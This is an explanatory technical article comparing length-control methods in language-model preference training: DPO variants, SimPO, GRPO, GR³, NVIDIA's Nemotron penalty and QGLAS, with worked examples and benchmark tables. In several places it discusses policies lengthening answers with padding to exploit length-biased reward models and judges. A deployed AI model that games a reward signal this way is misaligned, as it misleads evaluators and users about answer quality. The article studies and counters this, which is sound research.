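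They then tested averaging within TPO, along with a margin as in SimPO. This version produced shorter answers in the UltraFeedback runs, except with 5,000 prompts. Its Arena-Hard score was 0.6 points higher than TPO's with 10,000 prompts and 1.2 higher with 20,000, but 2.4 lower with 5,000 and 2.6 lower on the chat model. Larger margins made the answers longer despite the averaging, so a developer who raises SimPO's margin to improve quality should check length again.

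Imitation can also lower the win rate. When Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO on Llama-3, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, although accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

### What open training recipes use

Developers who publish their full training recipes have mostly chosen length-normalized DPO over SimPO. The most influential is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its models with their data and code. Its paper *Tulu 3* (2024) compared four algorithms by training an early version of the model on UltraFeedback with each and averaging the scores on a broad set of benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 55.7.

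| Algorithm | Runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model, so the researchers tuned it further and used it for their final 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. They also liked that it was simpler and faster than PPO, and they expected length normalization to reduce length bias.

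The comparison doesn't show that averaging caused the higher score. The best length-normalized run trained for one epoch, and the same settings with three epochs scored only 53.4. Ordinary DPO was run only once, for three epochs. With the same learning rate and number of epochs as DPO, the best length-normalized run scored 55.7, half a point more than DPO. The researchers didn't report answer lengths for these runs or test R-DPO or another loss with a length penalty.

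Among the six runs, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 15 with everything else fixed lifted the score from 46.8 to 55.7, so a badly scaled $\beta$ is a plausible reason for the drop on Mistral-Instruct. The final recipe uses $\beta=5$. For two answers of 400 tokens, this is equivalent to $\beta=0.0125$ in ordinary DPO, where the usual value is 0.1.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later compared SimPO with DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, using pairs of answers from two small models. DPO's average score was 63.4 and SimPO's was 62.4, even after a search over four pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO scored 28.4. These results support the decision not to use SimPO, but the comparison didn't test length control.

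Other work has since adopted the loss and its $\beta$ of 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used them for seven of eight open models, citing the Tülu 3 recommendation. It also describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is true only of this variant. Ai2 kept the same loss and $\beta$ for the 1-billion-parameter version of its next model family, OLMo 2, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which reran the published commands. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used both in experiments on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

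With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 also began to control length in the data. Many of its preference pairs match an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model, and the large model usually writes more. The AI judge that picks the winners for other pairs also tends to prefer longer answers. So Ai2 kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differ by at most 100 tokens. It did not apply this limit in other areas because extra length helped on reasoning tasks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses this preference data, so it has the same limit.

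Limiting the difference in tokens between two answers reduces some of the same length effect that averaging does. Dividing by length barely changes how answers of 900 and 1,000 tokens compare. But the filter also allows answers of 50 and 150 tokens, where the longer one contributes three times as many terms to an ordinary DPO loss.

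## Length control inside group-relative reinforcement learning

DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the policy has just generated, so a length correction can respond to the lengths the policy currently produces. Many current recipes sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A length penalty can push an answer below the average, so that training suppresses an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

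### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, uses a group average in place of PPO's second network. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks the result, scores each answer.
3. Subtracting the group's average reward $\bar r$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_r$ gives each answer's advantage $A_i$.
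4. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Only reward differences within a group matter, so a penalty of $\alpha$ per token lowers an answer's relative score only for the tokens it has beyond the group's average. An essay isn't penalized for being longer than the answer to a yes-or-no question, which weakens one objection to a constant penalty. But the penalty still has the most effect on prompts that call for long answers, because those answers vary by more tokens. With $\alpha=0.0001$, a 20% difference in length changes the reward by 0.002 for answers of about 100 tokens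 and by 0.04 for answers of about 2,000.

### Dividing by length can lengthen wrong answers

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages each answer's update over its tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this creates a length bias whose direction depends on the sign of the advantage. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.005 in a 200-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, dividing by length favors the short ones.

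Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by answer length and also drops the division by $\sigma_r$. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward leveled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the change to length division alone.

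The length bias may have little effect in ordinary GRPO, at least early in training. *R²PO* (2026) compared a base model with a GRPO model after 100 training steps, using 100 grade-school problems. Right answers averaged 212 tokens for both models. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 for the GRPO model, but this 5% difference is based only on the problems each model got wrong, which may be few. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the bias as minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. It reports a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The bias also occurs outside group-relative methods. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not.

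SimPO's gradient contains the same division, but there it often helped, probably because the winners in most preference data are longer. Dividing by length then mainly weakens the push toward long winners. In mathematics the wrong answers are often longer, as in the *R²PO* figures, so the division mainly weakens the push against long wrong answers. A chat policy trained on a length-biased reward model should resemble the preference data, because its above-average answers will tend to be longer. That is a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics.

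### How a small penalty reverses an advantage

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt between 0.76 and 0.82, and a developer subtracts 0.0001 per token:

| Reward | Tokens | Reward minus average | Penalized reward | Penalized reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 900 | +0.03 | 0.73 | −0.005 |
| 0.80 | 500 | +0.01 | 0.75 | +0.015 |
| 0.78 | 500 | −0.01 | 0.73 | −0.005 |
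| 0.76 | 300 | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.005 |

With the penalty, training makes the best answer less likely instead of reinforcing it most strongly. This happens to an answer with above-average reward whenever the penalty on its extra tokens exceeds its lead in reward. Here the best answer is 350 tokens longer than average and its reward is 0.03 higher, so any $\alpha$ above 0.03/350, or about 0.000086, makes training discourage it.

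Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the change, because the penalty brings the four rewards closer together and so makes the divisor smaller. The best answer's advantage goes from +1.34 to −0.58. If all four answers had scored 0.80, length alone would determine the advantages, and they would be the same for an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 as for one of 0.000001. A penalty that looks negligible can therefore dominate the advantages whenever the rewards in a group are nearly tied.

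Reversing an advantage can be correct. If the reward model scores answers too high by 0.0001 per token, the penalized rewards are accurate and the 900-token answer is below average. But if the extra 400 tokens contain useful detail, the penalty has trained the policy to avoid its best work. The rewards and token counts alone don't show which case applies, and methods designed never to reverse an advantage rely on the original reward being accurate.

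### GR³: multiplying the reward

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i}{1+\alpha\,|y_i|/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and the dimensionless coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly length reduces the reward. The argument for multiplying is that a subtracted penalty lets a policy raise its penalized reward by writing less, however bad the answer. Under GR³, a reward of zero stays zero at any length, and shortening an answer raises the reward more when the answer is better.

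To choose $\alpha$, the researchers require that a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length not have a negative advantage. They take the largest $\alpha$ that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups during a short trial. A good answer that is longer than average can still get a negative advantage. With $\alpha=0.1$, the four answers in the example easily meet the condition, but the best one ends up 0.014 below the group's average and the worst one 0.002 above it.

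For chat, the researchers trained Qwen3 models in non-reasoning mode for 400 steps with groups of 8 answers. The table gives Arena-Hard-Auto scores without length correction and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Average token counts are in parentheses.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | |
| Starting model | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
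| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | |
| Starting model | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers. GR³ scored slightly higher than GRPO while keeping answers almost at their original length, even though a length-biased judge would have favored GRPO's longer answers. On Qwen3-4B, the GRPO-trained model's length-controlled win rate fell below the starting model's, which suggests that much of the added text was padding.

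The chat runs used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, compared with 0.33 for mathematics. At that strength, an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. In a group averaging 1,200 tokens, this is roughly 0.000001 per token, the weakest penalty in *ODIN*'s search. Such a small penalty may have worked because the researchers subtracted a reference answer's score from each score and passed the difference through a logistic curve. Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 5 points to 6 adds 0.004 to the reward, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds 0.0002, which is less than an answer loses by being twice the average length. Once the policy easily beats the reference, even a tiny length factor can determine the advantages. This would fit the observation that length first rose during training and then fell.

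When rewards are close to 1 and $\alpha$ is small, multiplying is also almost the same as subtracting, since

$$\frac{r}{1+\alpha z}\approx r-\alpha r z$$

where $z$ is length relative to the group's average. A subtracted penalty of about the same strength is therefore the obvious control for the chat experiments, but the chat results don't include one.

In training curves for subtracted penalties at several strengths, answers shortened quickly and the task reward fell in every case. One possible explanation is that some groups tie on task reward. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, a subtracted penalty makes the shortest wrong answer the best in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that preference up to full strength however weak the penalty is. GR³ avoids this because all the rewards in such a group stay at zero. A weak subtracted penalty should be safer in chat,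 where reward models rarely produce exact ties.

In a separate chat experiment, the researchers turned GR³'s factor into a subtracted penalty that applied only above a reward threshold. Every threshold they tried gave a lower reward than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model's. But an answer that improves just enough to cross the threshold suddenly incurs the penalty, so the experiment tests the threshold as much as the subtraction. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a length penalty did not cause a collapse. The reasoning and final answers both grew moderately, and the final answers were shorter than without the penalty, when they grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed the same length.

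### Group-relative length control in Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open 30-billion-parameter model, describes a penalty that depends on where an answer's length falls within its group's range. The model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. A second language model compares final answers in pairs and scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Most of the growth in length was in the reasoning, which the second model doesn't judge, so NVIDIA's researchers don't regard the growth as exploitation of the reward. They do consider long reasoning wasteful on ordinary chat prompts.

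Their method treats the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each part, an answer gets the weight

$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

which is 1 for the shortest in the group and 0 for the longest. The reward then changes in two steps:

1. Subtract the group's average weight from each weight, multiply by 0.5 and add the result to the reward.
2. If the answer with the shortest reasoning has an original reward at or above the group's 80th percentile, add another 0.5. Do the same for the shortest final answer.

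An answer that is shortest in both parts and among the best in quality can gain 2 points relative to the longest one, which is half of the scores' 4-point range. Subtracting the average weight doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway.

Because the weight depends on the group's range of lengths, the method needs no set penalty per token. But it can exaggerate small differences. If the final answers in a group run from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest still gains 0.5 over the longest, as it would if they ran from 500 to 5,000. In the GR³ experiments, training on mathematics collapsed with a similar weight from Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model.

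NVIDIA's researchers report that the method reduced verbosity by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. They did not compare it with a plain length penalty, so the result does not show whether the method's extra parts are necessary.

Results from a later NVIDIA model suggest that the strength of group-relative penalties still needs tuning. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small conversational model whose reasoning and answers both grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. Its developers strengthened the group-relative penalties. For the other tasks, they stopped excluding answers cut off at the token limit from training. Both changes reduced length, but alternately tightening and loosening the controls gave better accuracy while keeping answers shorter. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

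### QGLAS: a bonus only for good short answers

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, keep length out of the reward altogether. Their method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), changes the advantages after quality has determined their signs:

1. Compute every advantage from the quality rewards alone.
2. Select the answers with a positive advantage and take their average length, $L_{\text{ref}}$.
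3. Give each selected answer shorter than $L_{\text{ref}}$ a coefficient $h_i$ that rises with the relative saving and reaches 1 when the answer is half as long as $L_{\text{ref}}$. All other answers get $h_i=0$.
4. Add $\lambda_g h_i$ to the advantage, where $\lambda_g$ is the strength for that group.

Since the bonus is never negative and goes only to answers that already have a positive advantage, no sign can change. The strength depends on how clearly quality separates the good answers. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, which don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, it is

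$$\lambda_g=s_{\text{all}}\left[\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\left(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right]$$

Here $s_{\text{all}}$ is the distance from the group's 25th percentile of reward to its maximum, and $s_+$ is the range of rewards among the selected answers. The ratio $s_+/s_{\text{all}}$ has an upper limit of 1. The bonus is large when the selected answers are nearly tied, so their lengths can determine which ranks highest, and it shrinks when one answer is clearly better.

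In the four-answer example, QGLAS selects the answers of 900 and 500 tokens, whose average length is 700. With the main settings of $\beta_{\min}=0.3$ and $\beta_{\max}=0.6$, the 500-token answer gets a bonus of 0.012, which raises its advantage from 0.01 to 0.022. The 900-token answer keeps its advantage of 0.03 and remains the most strongly reinforced.

Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and NVIDIA's method on Qwen3-4B and the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash. They trained on 13,000 open-ended prompts with GSPO, whose length bias affects all the methods alike. Each score below is the average of IFBench, which tests instruction following, and the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard. Token counts include reasoning. "Gain kept" is the share of the improvement from quality-only training that remains after length control.

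| | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | Gain kept | GLM score | Tokens | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.46 | 3,792 | – | 42.95 | 6,571 | – |
| Quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% | 60.30 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 55.14 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% | 54.80 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% | 60.03 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

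In a careful matched-length comparison on Qwen, Weng and colleagues tried five or six strengths for every method, and QGLAS was ahead throughout the range of lengths the methods shared. At about 46% compression, it kept 74.1% of the gain, compared with 53.5% for NVIDIA's method. Weng and colleagues repeated the matched Qwen runs with three random seeds, and QGLAS had the highest average of the three length-control methods with each seed. In direct comparisons, where 50 means equally good, QGLAS scored 58.7 on hard prompts and 65.9 on creative writing against GR³, and 55.1 and 70.1 against NVIDIA's method. The GLM results come from one run per method.

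The percentage of gain kept on Qwen mostly reflects creative writing, where quality-only training raised the score by 31.7 points. The same training raised the hard-prompt score by 5.4 points and lowered the IFBench score by 2.3. On hard prompts with Qwen, QGLAS scored 20.4 and NVIDIA's method scored 20.1, a difference within the variation between seeds. The GLM results give QGLAS broader support, since it led NVIDIA's method by 10.1 points on hard prompts.

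Quality-only training had lengthened answers by only about 10%, so the length-control methods mostly shortened answers below their starting length. That is harder than preventing growth, and much of the reduction may have come from reasoning that users don't read. The experiments therefore don't show how QGLAS would handle a policy that doubles its answers to exploit a reward model, as GRPO did in the GR³ chat experiments.

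### How much the reversals matter

Weng and colleagues applied GR³ with $\alpha=0.3$ to stored groups of answers and counted how often an advantage changed sign. The sign changed for 5.1% of answers with a learned reward model, 18.6% with a judge that used a checklist, and 11.5% with a judge that gave one overall score. When they reduced the same rewards to two values, such as pass and fail, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 0.7%. Graded rewards often differ only slightly within a group, so a small change in reward is more likely to move an answer from one side of the group average to the other.

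They retrained GR³ with each of three corrections to test whether the reversals did any harm. Setting reversed advantages to zero raised the gain kept from 75.5% to 86.8%. Restoring only the original sign gave 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage gave 80.0%. Compression stayed between 31% and 33%. Reversals account for at most about two fifths of the gap between GR³ and QGLAS. Ignoring the disputed answers worked better than reinforcing them according to the quality reward, perhaps because the reward was wrong about some of them.

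The rest of QGLAS's lead seems to come from adjusting the strength to each group. A fixed-strength version with the same restrictions never reversed an advantage, but it kept only 82.0% of the gain and compressed slightly less.

QGLAS does not correct a length-biased reward. If a reward model scores a padded answer above average, QGLAS reinforces that answer at full strength, and a shorter answer gets a bonus only if it also scored above average. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, treating a faulty quality reward as a separate problem. QGLAS could be combined with a corrected reward model such as ODIN's, but they didn't test this combination.

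### The missing test against a plain penalty

Weng and colleagues did not test a plain, tuned per-token penalty, even in the appendix. The closest method they tested is a version of QGLAS without its restrictions, which changes every answer's reward according to its length relative to the group's average. With its strength retuned to give 31.2% compression, this version kept 60.0% of the gain, but it still adjusts its strength to each group, so it isn't a plain penalty. This result and the fixed-strength result suggest that a plain penalty would keep less of the gain than QGLAS, but nobody has measured how much less. There is strong evidence that QGLAS improves on two other group-relative methods, but only indirect evidence that it improves on a plain penalty.

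Work on problems with checkable answers has compared fixed and adaptive controls more directly. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with penalties on individual steps. Applying the same fixed penalty to every step badly lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. An adaptive version, which varied the penalty from step to step, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, 25% fewer.

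The GR³ paper compares its method with a fixed cap, which gives no reward to answers over a set length. On AIME problems, a cap of 8,000 tokens gave 34.8% accuracy with 6,684 tokens, while GR³ reached 44.0% with 8,760. On the easier MATH500 problems, the cap nearly matched GR³ (87.6% against 88.7%). A penalty that adapts to the group can still do much worse than a fixed cap if it adapts to the wrong quantity. One that measured each answer's length against the spread of lengths in its group scored only 60.5% and 76.0% on MATH500 at two strengths.

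The missing test for chat would be feasible. Weng and colleagues used 160 to 240 GPU-hours for a Qwen3-4B run, so testing six values of $\alpha$ would take about 960 to 1,440 GPU-hours, roughly as many as their QGLAS search. In a group averaging 2,800 tokens, GR³ at their setting of $\alpha=0.3$ reduces the reward of an average-length answer that scores 0.5 by about 0.00003 for each extra token. A search over penalties from 0.00001 to 0.0001 per token would therefore probably include one that produces answers as long as QGLAS's.
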